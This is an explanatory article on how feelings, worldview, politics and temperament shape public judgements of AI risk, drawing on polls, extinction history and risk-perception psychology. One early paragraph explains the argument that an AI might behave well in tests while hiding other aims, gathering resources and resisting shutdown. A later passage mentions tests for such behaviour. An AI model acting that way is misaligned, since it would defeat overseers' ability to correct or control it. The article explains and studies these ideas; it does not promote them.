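# How affect, worldview and temperament shape public perception of AI risk

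## The terms and measures needed to study how people judge AI risk

Public perception of AI risk means people's beliefs, feelings and preferences about the harm artificial intelligence (AI) might do. It varies widely, even among people who have the same facts. To explain this variation, researchers have studied people's feelings about technology, their moods, politics and personalities, the stories they inherited about the end of the world, and their attitudes to death.

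A talk at Harvard University in March 2026 gives a small example of how differently people can respond to the same warning about AI. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. He then answered questions from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and from the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the listeners just before and just after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 33% raised their estimate of the risk, 61% gave the same answer and 7% lowered it.

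Information accounts for some of this. Among the 15 listeners who had heard only a little about the topic before, 60% raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did. But the other 40% of that group listened to the same hour and did not change their estimates, and people's starting estimates did not predict who would. Some of those who did not change were already alarmed, since the median estimate was around 50% when people arrived. The remaining difference could come from how each listener already felt about AI, what kind of day they had had, how much they trust technology companies, or how easily they worry in general.

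### Risk, feeling and outlook

In everyday speech, a risk is a chance of something bad. Researchers usually use the word to cover both how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 survey in which 400 American voters rated AI dangers on both. The voters put extinction and the collapse of civilisation among the most severe. But when Dreksler and colleagues multiplied likelihood by severity, information warfare and cyberattacks were among the risks that stood out, because voters thought them much more likely.

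An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An AI system that left people alive but permanently took all important decisions away from them would count. P(doom), or "probability of doom", is the probability a person gives that AI will cause such a catastrophe. People's answers depend heavily on what the question tells them to assume. Kestin and Soares asked their audience to suppose that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and the mean answer before the talk was 50.5%. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answered a similar question without that condition, and the mean was 16.2% and the median 5%. The surveys also differed in other ways, including that people who choose to attend a talk about extinction are not a random sample.

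The public's apparent view also depends on which average is reported. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1% and the median was about 15%. A journalist could report either figure as what the public thinks.

Affect is the quick sense that something is good or bad, which people feel before or alongside reasoning, such as slight unease on reading that a hospital now uses AI. An emotion is more definite and is about something, as when an illustrator fears that image generators will end her career. A mood lasts longer, is diffuse and is not about anything in particular. Someone who has been low for weeks may find every story about AI a little darker, even though their mood is not about AI.

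The source of a feeling also matters. Integral feeling is caused by the thing being judged, such as the unease a person feels when watching an armed drone choose its own target and still feels when asked about military AI. Incidental feeling comes from something else, such as bad weather or an unrelated news story. Either kind can influence a judgement of risk, including through the affect heuristic, the habit of judging something's risks and benefits by how much one likes or dislikes it overall.

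A worldview is a person's general picture of how society and the world work and should work. Someone who believes that powerful organisations tend to escape control will probably expect the same of AI companies. Ideology is the political part of a worldview, and surveys usually measure it as left-right position or party. It can divide opinion on AI at one time and not at another. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives had this worry in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026.

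Temperament means a person's stable tendencies to feel and react in certain ways. Psychologists usually measure it by personality traits such as neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions often and strongly. A person who scores high on neuroticism might worry about AI much as they worry about money, health and flying.

### What "AI risk" covers

The argument that advanced AI could escape human control starts with how AI systems are made. Developers train a modern system by strengthening the behaviour they want, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and they cannot yet reliably check what aims the training has produced. A system might therefore behave well in tests but pursue something else when it has more freedom. Most aims are easier to achieve with more resources and without interruption, so a system far more capable than people could have reason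 to gather resources, hide what it was doing and resist being switched off. If it succeeded, people might never regain control, and might die as a side effect. Critics dispute every step. Kestin, at Harvard, suggested that language models may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to interpret human goals and values because they learn from human writing. The usual reply is that a system can understand a value without acting on it.

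Surveys use "AI risk" to cover much more than human extinction. YouGov (2026) asked Americans about fifteen more immediate harms, including deepfakes (realistic fake video and audio), the loss of jobs and privacy, harmful weapons, crime and worse mental health. Each harm concerned at least 65% of those asked about it, while 45% were concerned about the end of the human race. People also distinguish misuse from loss of control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own.

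People also worry about AI's risks to children, perhaps unusually strongly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children had the greatest potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. Someone unmoved by the Harvard talk might still be very worried about AI in schools, so "worried about AI" covers more than one attitude.

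### What surveys measure

An attitude has thinking, feeling and acting parts. Dreksler and colleagues drew on a database of 189 studies of public opinion on AI from 2014 to 2023, and found that 88% of the questions were about what people think, 7% about what they do and 4% about what they feel. Researchers studying how feelings shape views of AI therefore have relatively few direct measurements of those feelings.

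The main kinds of question look like this:

| Kind of question | What people answer | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | How probable it is that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | Kestin and Soares, before the talk | Median in the 40–60% range |
| Concern | How concerned they are that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| Felt emotion | Which words describe their feelings about advances in AI | YouGov | 23% chose "scared" |
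| Policy support | Whether AI should be more or less regulated | YouGov | 75% wanted more regulation |
| Priority | Whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Kestin and Soares, before the talk | 93% agreed |

The three YouGov results come from the same 1,099 people in the same week. A journalist could use them to report that a quarter, nearly half or three quarters of Americans are worried about AI.

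Concern is the hardest of these to interpret. Dreksler and colleagues point out that a respondent who says "very concerned" may mean that the event is likely, or only that it would be terrible if it happened. The question also usually doesn't specify whether the concern is for oneself or for society, which can change the answer a lot. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that 48.6% of Americans rated AI as highly risky for society, but only 24.1% rated it as highly risky for themselves.

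People's concern about a risk can also differ from how likely they think it is. In April 2023, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction. More people thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to end humanity than thought so of AI (62% against 44%), but fewer were concerned about it (42% against 46%). In the same poll, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race in general, slightly fewer than were concerned about AI ending it. If concern depended only on probability, at least as many people would be concerned about extinction in general, since it includes extinction by AI. Naming a cause seems to make the danger easier to imagine.

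Felt fear is also distinct, because a person can judge a danger serious without being frightened. Most people who buy fire insurance, for example, do not lie awake thinking about fire. YouGov's "scared" item asked about advances in AI generally, so some of those who ticked it may have been thinking of jobs or deepfakes.

People can support regulation without fearing AI or having a high p(doom). Before the Harvard talk, 43% of the audience put the risk below 40%, and 93% agreed that reducing it should be a global priority, so at least 36% held both views. These views are consistent, because a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify precautions. People who see AI as risky can even support a dangerous use of it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study in nine countries, found that people who saw more risk in AI were more favourable to military AI, the opposite of what it had predicted.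 One explanation it offers is that some people worry about AI because they think it is powerful, and want their own side to have it.

Survey answers about priority depend on whether respondents have to choose between AI and other issues. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten American adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters who had to name their top two issues. Only 6% named AI, although 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. "Don't care" is probably too strong, because many of the voters who thought extinction likely but didn't name AI may care and still put the cost of living first.

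Studies also differ in how they recruit respondents. Of the 112 that Dreksler and colleagues could classify, only 18% used probability samples, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Another 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments.

### Correlations, experiments and the size of an effect

Much of the research linking personality or politics to views of AI rests on correlations. The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1. At 0 there is no straight-line relation between two measures. A positive r means that people who score high on one tend to score high on the other, and a negative r means that they tend to score low on it. At Harvard the correlation between prior familiarity with the topic and the change in a listener's estimate was −0.38: the more people already knew, the less their estimates tended to rise. (Kestin and Soares used a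 variant called Spearman's ρ, which works on rank order and reads the same way.)

A correlation does not show what causes what. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never did. Using AI might make people worry, or worried people might try the tools to see what they are like. A third factor, such as age, might also influence both, since adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65 and young people tend to use AI more.

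An experiment deals with this by assigning people to conditions at random, so that the groups differ only by chance in age, politics and everything else. Political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three such experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, showing some people headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk and others headlines about its present harms. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the headlines caused the difference. YouGov's 2023 poll also randomly assigned people to one of three wordings of a question about a six-month pause in AI development, and support was 57%, 61% and 60%. With about 330 people per wording, chance alone could easily produce a four-point gap, so the poll gives no good reason to think the wording mattered.

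The Harvard study had no such comparison group. The talk may well have changed minds, but some people may have changed their answers because they felt they should after listening to the speaker, and the design cannot separate the two effects.

Researchers often express the size of an effect in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their mean. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. Suppose worry about AI, on a scale from 0 to 10, has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A news story that raises the mean to 5.4 has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The average reader of the story would be more worried than roughly 58% of people who had not read it.

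Correlations can be converted into similar terms. If neuroticism and worry about AI correlate at r = 0.20 (an invented figure, but a common size in personality research), neuroticism explains 4% of the variance, or spread, in people's worry, because 0.20 squared is 0.04. The other 96% goes with other things, including measurement error. As a rule of thumb, if we split people at the median on both measures, about 60 of every 100 high scorers on neuroticism will be in the more worried half, compared with 40 of every 100 low scorers. These figures are exact when 0.20 is the correlation between the two splits. If it is the correlation between full scores that follow bell curves, they are nearer 56 and 44. A correlation of this size can be worth knowing about in a population, but it is nearly useless for guessing what one particular anxious person thinks.

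Statistical significance means only that chance alone would seldom produce a result as large. In a sample of 2,500 people, even a correlation of r = 0.04 passes the usual test, though it explains less than 0.2% of the variance.

### Three ways to read the cause of a belief

If good studies established that anxious people give a higher p(doom) than calm people, that would be a fact about where these beliefs come from, and it could mean quite different things.

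A link between anxiety and perceived AI risk could be a bias, if anxiety raises people's estimates or calm lowers them regardless of the facts. It could also be a source of evidence, if anxious people notice warning signs that others miss or if their unease reflects real experience of technology going wrong. Or people's answers could express values. Two people may agree that the chance of catastrophe is 5% but disagree about whether the possible benefits make it worth taking. When Eom and colleagues asked whether creating AI is wrong regardless of the potential benefits, 26.5% of respondents at least somewhat agreed, and a better estimate of the probabilities would not necessarily change their minds.

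The same interpretations are possible for someone who is relaxed about AI because a chatbot has been pleasant and useful, because their party favours the industry, or because they are not prone to worry. It is hard to tell which interpretation is right for each influence and each kind of survey answer.

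## How people came to believe humanity could end, and what that history adds to views of AI

People have to believe that humanity can die out before they can believe that AI could kill everyone. For most of Western history, almost nobody believed humanity could die out. The idea became believable in stages over roughly two centuries, and people judging AI today have inherited arguments, images and stories from each stage.

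### Existential moods from antiquity to AI

In *Human Extinction* (2024), the philosopher Émile Torres divides the history of thinking about extinction into "existential moods". An existential mood is a period's shared answers to questions such as whether extinction is possible, how likely it is, how soon it could come and what might cause it. It consists largely of beliefs, unlike the moods psychologists study, although Torres thinks people also feel it as a kind of background gloom.

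Some ancient Greeks believed that humanity would die out and later return. Xenophanes, born around 570 BC, knew of marine fossils on Mediterranean islands and concluded that the Earth alternates between wet and dry phases. He thought that each wet phase killed all humans and that they returned when it ended. Christianity later made even temporary extinction hard to imagine. As Torres explains in Salon's *We're all gonna die!*, Christians believed that every person is immortal and that people are essential to God's plan. They expected the world to end but humanity to survive in heaven or hell.

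In the nineteenth century, many educated people stopped accepting the Christian account, and in the 1850s physicists formulated the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that usable energy runs down over time. They realised that the Sun would eventually burn out and the Earth would freeze. Extinction now seemed certain, but tens of millions of years away. H. G. Wells used the idea in his 1895 novel *The Time Machine*. Writers had imagined the end of humanity decades before this evidence existed, though, as in Byron's poem "Darkness" (1816) and Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826).

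After Hiroshima, most people expected another world war to ruin civilisation but leave survivors. Torres dates the fear that nuclear war could end humanity to the mid-1950s, when the United States tested hydrogen bombs in the Marshall Islands. One test, Castle Bravo, was 2.5 times as powerful as its designers expected, and scientists detected its radioactive particles in North America, India, Europe and Australia. This suggested that a war with many such bombs might poison the whole planet. In December 1954 the philosopher Bertrand Russell warned around eight million radio listeners of "universal death". Over the following decades scientists added other possible causes of extinction, including engineered pathogens, nuclear winter and "ultra-intelligent" machines.

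Most scientists still thought humanity was safe from nature in the short run, because they believed natural disasters were always local. In 1980 a team proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, after finding a thin layer rich in iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust, at sites around the world. About ten years later, the discovery of a crater of the right age in Mexico convinced most of the doubters. A sudden natural mass extinction had happened before, so it could happen again.

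According to Torres, the present mood rests on the belief that the worst is yet to come and that this century will be more dangerous than the last, with climate change and AI as the main worries. In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, Torres (2026) links this mood to AI "doomerism". The title is a political scientist's reply when Torres asked him, around 2017, how he was doing. Torres thinks the world's situation has worsened since then and that the decline seems to be speeding up.

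It isn't clear how many people share such a mood. For earlier periods, Torres relies mostly on scientists, philosophers and novelists, whose feelings may not have been typical. Present-day polls suggest a divided public. In the Rethink Priorities survey, the most common estimate of the extinction risk from AI was only about 1%. The blogger nescio13 (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, also observes that fear of climate catastrophe and fear of AI occur in almost completely separate groups of scientifically literate people. If a single mood were producing both fears, we would expect the same people to have both.

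Writers also disagree about how to tell this history. Thomas Moynihan, another historian of the idea, presents the discovery that humanity could go extinct as a triumph of Enlightenment reason, while Torres presents it as a series of traumas. *Elites Against Extinction*, published in the Los Angeles Review of Books, criticises Moynihan's version for repeating Silicon Valley's view that humanity must embrace new technology to fulfil its potential.

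### Earlier panics and false alarms

Torres writes that before Castle Bravo almost nobody worried that humanity might soon destroy itself. *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (Harper, 2024) gives several counterexamples from the 1920s. Winston Churchill wrote in 1924 that humanity had acquired the tools for "its own extermination". The biologist J. B. S. Haldane feared the energy inside the atom. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), robots wipe out the human race.

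Tyler Austin Harper, who researches Western fears of extinction, argues that rapid changes in science, technology and geopolitics set off short "extinction panics", which fade as people get used to the changes. The panics of the 1920s and 2020s, for instance, both followed a pandemic. He thinks prominent people who fear losing their position create and spread these panics, and he worries that believing doom is certain gives everyone else an excuse not to act.

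Others have made similar arguments about technology in general. In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that people exaggerate the dangers of new information technology, partly because of nostalgia and because bad news sells. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben described a cycle in which people worry about a new technology's effect on the young, politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start almost from scratch instead of building on research into the previous technology. Before they have learned much, a newer technology arrives and the worry shifts to it. Orben's examples include radio, video games and social media.

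Orben's cycle fits today's worries about chatbots and children well. It doesn't imply that these worries are false, because in her account the research usually comes too late to settle the matter. It also has little bearing on fears of extinction, because people didn't fear that radio would end humanity.

Harper's examples show that a panic can contain good predictions. Churchill imagined a bomb the size of an orange that could destroy a township, and Haldane was writing about atomic energy twenty years before Hiroshima. Both were roughly right about the weapons but have so far been wrong about extinction. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes the same pattern in people between the wars, who reasoned correctly that weapons would become more destructive and then extrapolated to the end of civilisation. Harper accepts that some fears, including those of nuclear war,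 had a real basis, and he wants governments to take AI risk seriously. The "schedule" in his title is harder to defend, since two similar decades do not establish a cycle. Fear of AI is also not limited to prominent people now, although the public may have picked it up from them.

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies goes much further in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, calling the existential threat from AI "nonsense" and listing earlier alarms that he says all proved wrong. Some clearly did. The *New Republic* announced an age of famine in 1964, and writers in the early 1970s thought the planet could not sustain 4 billion people, about half the present number. But Lewis also counts a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions as wrong because, he says, Covid-19 killed 7 million. That is roughly the number of deaths governments reported.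 The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the warning was not far off.

Even if every past alarm about human extinction was false, that would give only limited reassurance. Suppose there have been 20 such alarms. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, adds one to the number of true alarms and two to the total, so the chance that the next alarm is true is (0 + 1) / (20 + 2), or about 4.5%. The 20 is invented and the rule uses no information about AI, so the figure is only an illustration, though it happens to be close to the 5% that the median AI researcher gave in 2023. A history of false alarms is a good reason to doubt someone who is 90% sure of doom and can't say why, but it isn't enough to dismiss the risk as nonsense.

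### Nuclear fear and lost trust

Lewis also tries to explain why people fear AI. He argues that nuclear war was the one technological danger that really threatened humanity's existence, and that it became a template. Audiences learned from films such as *The Day the Earth Stood Still* and *Dr. Strangelove* that uncontrolled science puts humanity at risk, and he thinks people now apply that lesson to AI. He adds that the 9/11 attacks, the 2008 financial crisis and defeats in the Middle East made Americans doubt that anyone can manage change.

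The nuclear template can't be the whole explanation, because *R.U.R.* came out 25 years before the bomb. Lewis's idea also seems to imply that people who grew up during the Cold War would fear AI most, but YouGov's 2023 poll found that young people were more concerned. Young people might have absorbed nuclear fear from films, but allowing for that makes the idea hard to disprove.

Lost trust may explain the fear better, and it could also be a sensible reason for concern. Someone who watched regulators miss a financial crisis has some evidence about how well they would handle AI. Lewis assumes the fear is baseless, but his explanation would work just as well if the fear were justified. The nuclear comparison can also support alarm. As nescio13 points out, many who feared nuclear technology worked on it or on related technologies, and many who fear AI help to develop it.

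### What humanity's survival can show

Harper finds some hope in humanity's survival, since nearly every generation expected to be the last. But if humanity had died out, nobody would be here to look back on it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom showed in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) how this can make the past look safer than it was.

Suppose 1,000 planets like Earth each have a 50% chance of a catastrophe, and each catastrophe has a 90% chance of killing everyone. On average, 500 planets have no catastrophe, 450 lose everyone, and 50 have a catastrophe with survivors. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50, or 9%, have a catastrophe in their past. Historians on the 550 planets would put the risk of a catastrophe at 9%, when it was 50%.

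This argument only applies to disasters that would have left nobody to notice. If the famines predicted in the 1960s had happened on that scale, we would know about them, so those predictions were genuine false alarms. Philosophers also disagree about whether people should treat their own existence as evidence that the risk was low, given that low-risk worlds contain more survivors.

Humanity's long record of survival helps us estimate the risk from old dangers, but there is no comparable record for AI. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall reasoned in *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (2019) that, since our species has lasted at least 200,000 years, the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

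Some alarms may also look false because people acted on them. Harper's example is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war less than a year after Churchill warned about poison gas. Armies did not use chemical weapons on European battlefields in the Second World War, but fear of retaliation may have mattered more than the treaty, which did not stop Italy from using gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s. The ozone layer is a clearer case. Scientists warned that certain chemicals were destroying it, governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the layer is now recovering. Anyone counting past alarms should separate the mistaken ones from those that led to a fix.

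### What fiction supplies

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal examined 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) and identified four hopes about AI, each with a matching fear. People hope AI will let them live much longer, but fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope for a life without work, but fear becoming useless. They hope machines will satisfy their desires, but fear that people will then stop needing each other. They hope AI will give them power over others, but fear that the machines will turn on them. In each pair, whether the hope or the fear comes true depends on who has control.

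Fiction can make AI seem less dangerous as well as more. In *R.U.R.*, a character says that the robots hate everything human. AI safety researchers argue that a very capable system with the wrong aim could be dangerous without any hatred. Someone who dismisses the risk because machines will never hate us is therefore rejecting the play's scenario without addressing the researchers' argument.

*Scary Robots* (2019), by Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan, surveyed more than 1,000 people in Britain about these eight hopes and fears. Only the prospects of an easier life and a longer one produced more excitement than concern. The survey can't show whether people got these ideas from fiction.

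Experiments on stories in general give more direct evidence. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard (2016) combined many such experiments and found that stories shift people's beliefs towards the view in the story, with an average correlation of 0.17, or about 3% of the variance. These experiments usually measure beliefs soon after people encounter the story. Surveys of filmgoers are harder to interpret. Anthony Leiserowitz (2004) found that Americans who had seen *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film about sudden climate catastrophe, were more worried about climate change than those who hadn't, but worried people may have been more likely to see it.

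Occasionally a story has a much larger effect on one person. Harper reports that when *R.U.R.* opened in Tokyo in 1923, the biologist Makoto Nishimura took its warning so seriously that he tried to create benevolent robots to save humanity from malevolent ones.

### End-of-world beliefs and views of global risk

In *End of world beliefs are common* (2026), Matthew Billet, Cindel White, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan studied what people believe about the end of the world. Earlier researchers had mostly asked only whether people thought the end was near. Billet and colleagues developed a 25-item questionnaire with five dimensions through six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. After preregistering their hypotheses and analysis, they gave it in mid-2025 to 1,409 American adults, recruited from among Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews,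 Muslims and people with no religion.

The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. People rated how severe the risk was, how much of it they could tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. The actions included spending 10% of GDP, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, and StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) report these associations:

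| Dimension | What it measures | What higher scores went with |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived closeness | How soon the end will come | Seeing risks as more severe; more support for extreme action |
| Anthropogenic causality | Whether humans will cause it | Seeing risks as more severe |
| Theogenic causality | Whether God or another supernatural force will cause it | Less support for extreme action |
| Personal control | How much influence a person feels they have over it | More tolerance of risk; more support for extreme action |
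| Emotional valence | Whether the end will ultimately be good | More tolerance of risk; more support for extreme action |

Belief in human causation and belief in divine causation are measured on separate scales, so a person can hold both, for example by thinking that God will use a war to end the world. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims scored high on divine causation and tended to see the end more positively. Non-religious people scored very low on divine causation and on positive views of the end. But according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, religious and non-religious people agreed that humans play an important part in the fate of the species.

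The association with closeness is perhaps the most surprising. Billet says in UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* that people who think the world is about to end "care deeply", though one might expect them to stop caring about the future. At least in survey answers, this also counts against Harper's worry that belief in doom makes people give up. The researchers could not explain why people who saw the end as a good thing were also keener on extreme action to prevent global threats.

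Nearly a third of the sample expected the world to end in their lifetime. National polls have found similar figures, although they ask a slightly different question. In a Pew Research Center poll, for example, about 40% of Americans said humanity is living in the end times. Billet explains in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people mean human extinction by "the end of the world", some mean the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others mean the destruction of the planet, so these answers are not estimates of extinction risk.

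End-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variance in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16% in how much risk they would tolerate, according to StudyFinds. These are large shares for such research. The associations remained when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. But part of the link is almost automatic, because someone who thinks humans will soon destroy the world can hardly rate nuclear war as a minor problem. Causation could also run the other way, if reading about AI or climate change leads people to expect the end soon.

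The study is better evidence about global risks in general than about AI. The sample was divided among five kinds of risk, which left only about 280 people for each. The examples of technological risk were AI and disinformation, so some of the people who called that risk severe may have been thinking mainly of disinformation.

People may also say that the end is near without acting on it. In a May 2012 Ipsos poll, one in seven people around the world said it was near. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) points out that few seem to have taken out large loans expecting never to have to repay them. Some may have enjoyed the idea without quite believing it, and others may have believed it but felt little, a reaction known as psychic numbing.

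### Does fear of AI repeat a religious story?

Some scholars think that even secular predictions about AI follow a religious pattern. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing with popular books on robotics and AI. The ancient writers felt alienated from the world and expected God to replace it with a better one, where people would have new, perfect bodies. The robotics writers expected people to upload their minds into machines and live in a virtual paradise, with evolution taking the place of God. An essay on AI from the Social Science Research Council describes a similar sequence, in which a crisis leads to a utopia, either a heavenly kingdom or a technologically advanced society without scarcity.

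This comparison fits hopes for AI better than fears of it, because nobody reaches paradise if AI kills everyone. In *Human Extinction*, whose first chapter is titled "An Apocalypse Without Kingdom", Torres argues that Christianity made extinction almost unthinkable because believers expected humanity to survive the end of the world. The comparison works best for people who expect AI to bring either extinction or paradise within a few years.

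A resemblance might help explain why the idea appeals to people, but it can't settle whether the idea is true. Scholars have made the same comparison about climate change, and the planet is still warming. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* (2026), a cross-national study of climate risk perception, cites work that treats climate change as a "secular or green eschatology", a non-religious account of the end of the world.

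It is more useful to ask how people arrived at a prediction and whether anything could change their minds. Climate scientists can point to the record of their past predictions. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 past projections of global temperature with what happened, and 10 were consistent with the observations. Nobody can have a record like that for extinction by AI, but researchers can already test some of the smaller claims in the argument for it, such as that AI systems behave differently when a situation looks like a test, or that they act to avoid being switched off. A person who would lower their p(doom) if such tests gave more reassuring results is relying on evidence, even if their conclusion resembles the Book of Revelation. The same standard applies to people who expect AI to end disease and poverty, a prediction that resembles religious descriptions of heaven.

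## Dread, liking and mood in risk judgements, from the 1970s to tests on AI

Some dangers frighten people much more than others that kill just as many. Inherited stories about the end of the world give people some idea of what a catastrophe caused by AI would look like, but they don't explain this difference. Psychologists began to measure it in the 1970s by asking people about nuclear power, cars and food colouring, and researchers now use some of the same methods to study views of AI.

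### Dread and the unknown

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer how much risk Americans would accept from how much they already tolerated. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues thought it would be better to ask people. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), they gave a list of 30 activities and technologies to 76 people in Oregon, mostly members of the League of Women Voters. Some judged each item's benefit to society, and others judged its risk of death. Everyone then rated each item on nine scales from 1 to 7. One scale ran from risks that kill people one at a time to risks that kill many at once, and another from risks people can think about calmly to risks they dread "on the level of a gut reaction".

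The researchers reduced the nine scales with factor analysis, a method that uses the correlations between related ratings to find a few dimensions behind them. If the hazards that people call new are usually also the ones they call poorly understood and slow to cause harm, those three scales carry much of the same information, and a single score can summarize them. Two such scores, or factors, captured most of the differences between the 30 hazards.

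Fischhoff and his colleagues called the factors "dread risk" and "unknown risk". Hazards scored high on dread if people thought them catastrophic, certain to be fatal and frightening. They scored high on the unknown factor if people thought them new, involuntary, delayed and poorly understood by scientists and by those exposed. In later studies, lack of control became part of dread, and involuntariness has become more closely associated with it. Dread in this sense is a cluster of judgements about a hazard, so people can rate a hazard high on dread without feeling frightened as they answer.

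In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic described a larger study of 81 hazards. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Nuclear power had extreme scores on nearly every scale. Members of the League of Women Voters and students ranked it the riskiest of the original 30 items, while a group of risk experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings followed annual deaths much more closely than the lay rankings did.

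Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 83 Americans recruited online, but dropped eight for not reading the instructions. People's ranking of the hazards had hardly changed in almost 40 years, although many of the real risks had. The same two factors appeared, and dread had more influence than before.

The link between dread and perceived risk is partly circular, since someone who rates a hazard as frightening and then as risky may be reporting the same reaction twice. The analysis also uses averages across people, so it can explain why people worry more about nuclear power than about skiing, but not why one person worries about nuclear power more than their neighbour does. Lennart Sjöberg argued in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) that these dimensions explain only about 20% of the variance in perceived risk when researchers analyse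 individual answers.

### Where AI would fall

AI was not on the lists of 30 or 81 hazards, and surveys about AI rarely ask the nine questions. The table gives a rough estimate of how people might answer them for two very different cases. It groups the questions as the later studies did, with control and voluntariness under dread.

| Factor | Question | AI causing human extinction | Using a chatbot at work |
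|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | Do people take the risk voluntarily? | No | Often |
| Dread | Can they avoid harm by their own skill or care? | No | To a large extent |
| Dread | Does it kill many people at once? | Yes | No |
| Dread | Do people dread it? | Some do | Mostly not |
| Dread | Is a mishap fatal? | Yes, by definition | Very rarely |
| Unknown | Is the harm delayed? | Probably by years | Sometimes |
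| Unknown | Do those exposed understand the risk? | Poorly | Partly |
| Unknown | Does science understand it? | Experts disagree | Partly |
| Unknown | Is it new? | Yes | Yes |

Extinction by AI would score high on both the dread and unknown factors, close to where people put nuclear accidents. Using a chatbot would score low on dread and fairly high on the unknown factor. Someone asked about "AI" without further detail might have either case in mind, so a single dread score for AI would be hard to interpret. Familiarity could also lower AI's score on the unknown factor by making the technology seem less new and mysterious, but getting used to chatbots does not make extinction any less catastrophic or involuntary.

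If the 1987 pattern holds for AI, people who picture extinction will probably want strict regulation even if they think extinction is unlikely. Whether governments ought to give extra weight to dreaded risks is a separate, ethical question.

### The affect heuristic

Dread concerns the features of a hazard, but other researchers studied the simpler question of whether people like it. Slovic, Peters and colleagues (2005), in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, distinguish "risk as feelings", a fast and intuitive reaction to danger, from "risk as analysis", which uses logic and scientific evidence. They use the affect heuristic to explain how risk as feelings works.

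Suppose a survey asks someone how risky facial recognition is. To answer analytically, they would have to estimate how often it fails, how badly those failures hurt people and how many people it affects, and few of us know any of this. But the words bring images to mind, perhaps of unlocking a phone or of police scanning a crowd, and experience has attached good or bad feelings to each image. If the overall feeling is bad, the person answers "very risky". When the next question asks how beneficial the technology is, they answer "not very" based on the same feeling, usually without noticing that they have used it twice.

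This would explain why people who think a technology is risky usually also think it has little benefit, a pattern that had puzzled researchers. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) argues that risk and benefit should rise together in the real world, if they are related at all, because societies keep some dangerous things that are useful, such as cars, and tend to ban things that are dangerous and useless. In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Slovic found that people who liked an activity or technology tended to judge its risks as low and its benefits as high, while people who disliked it tended to do the opposite.

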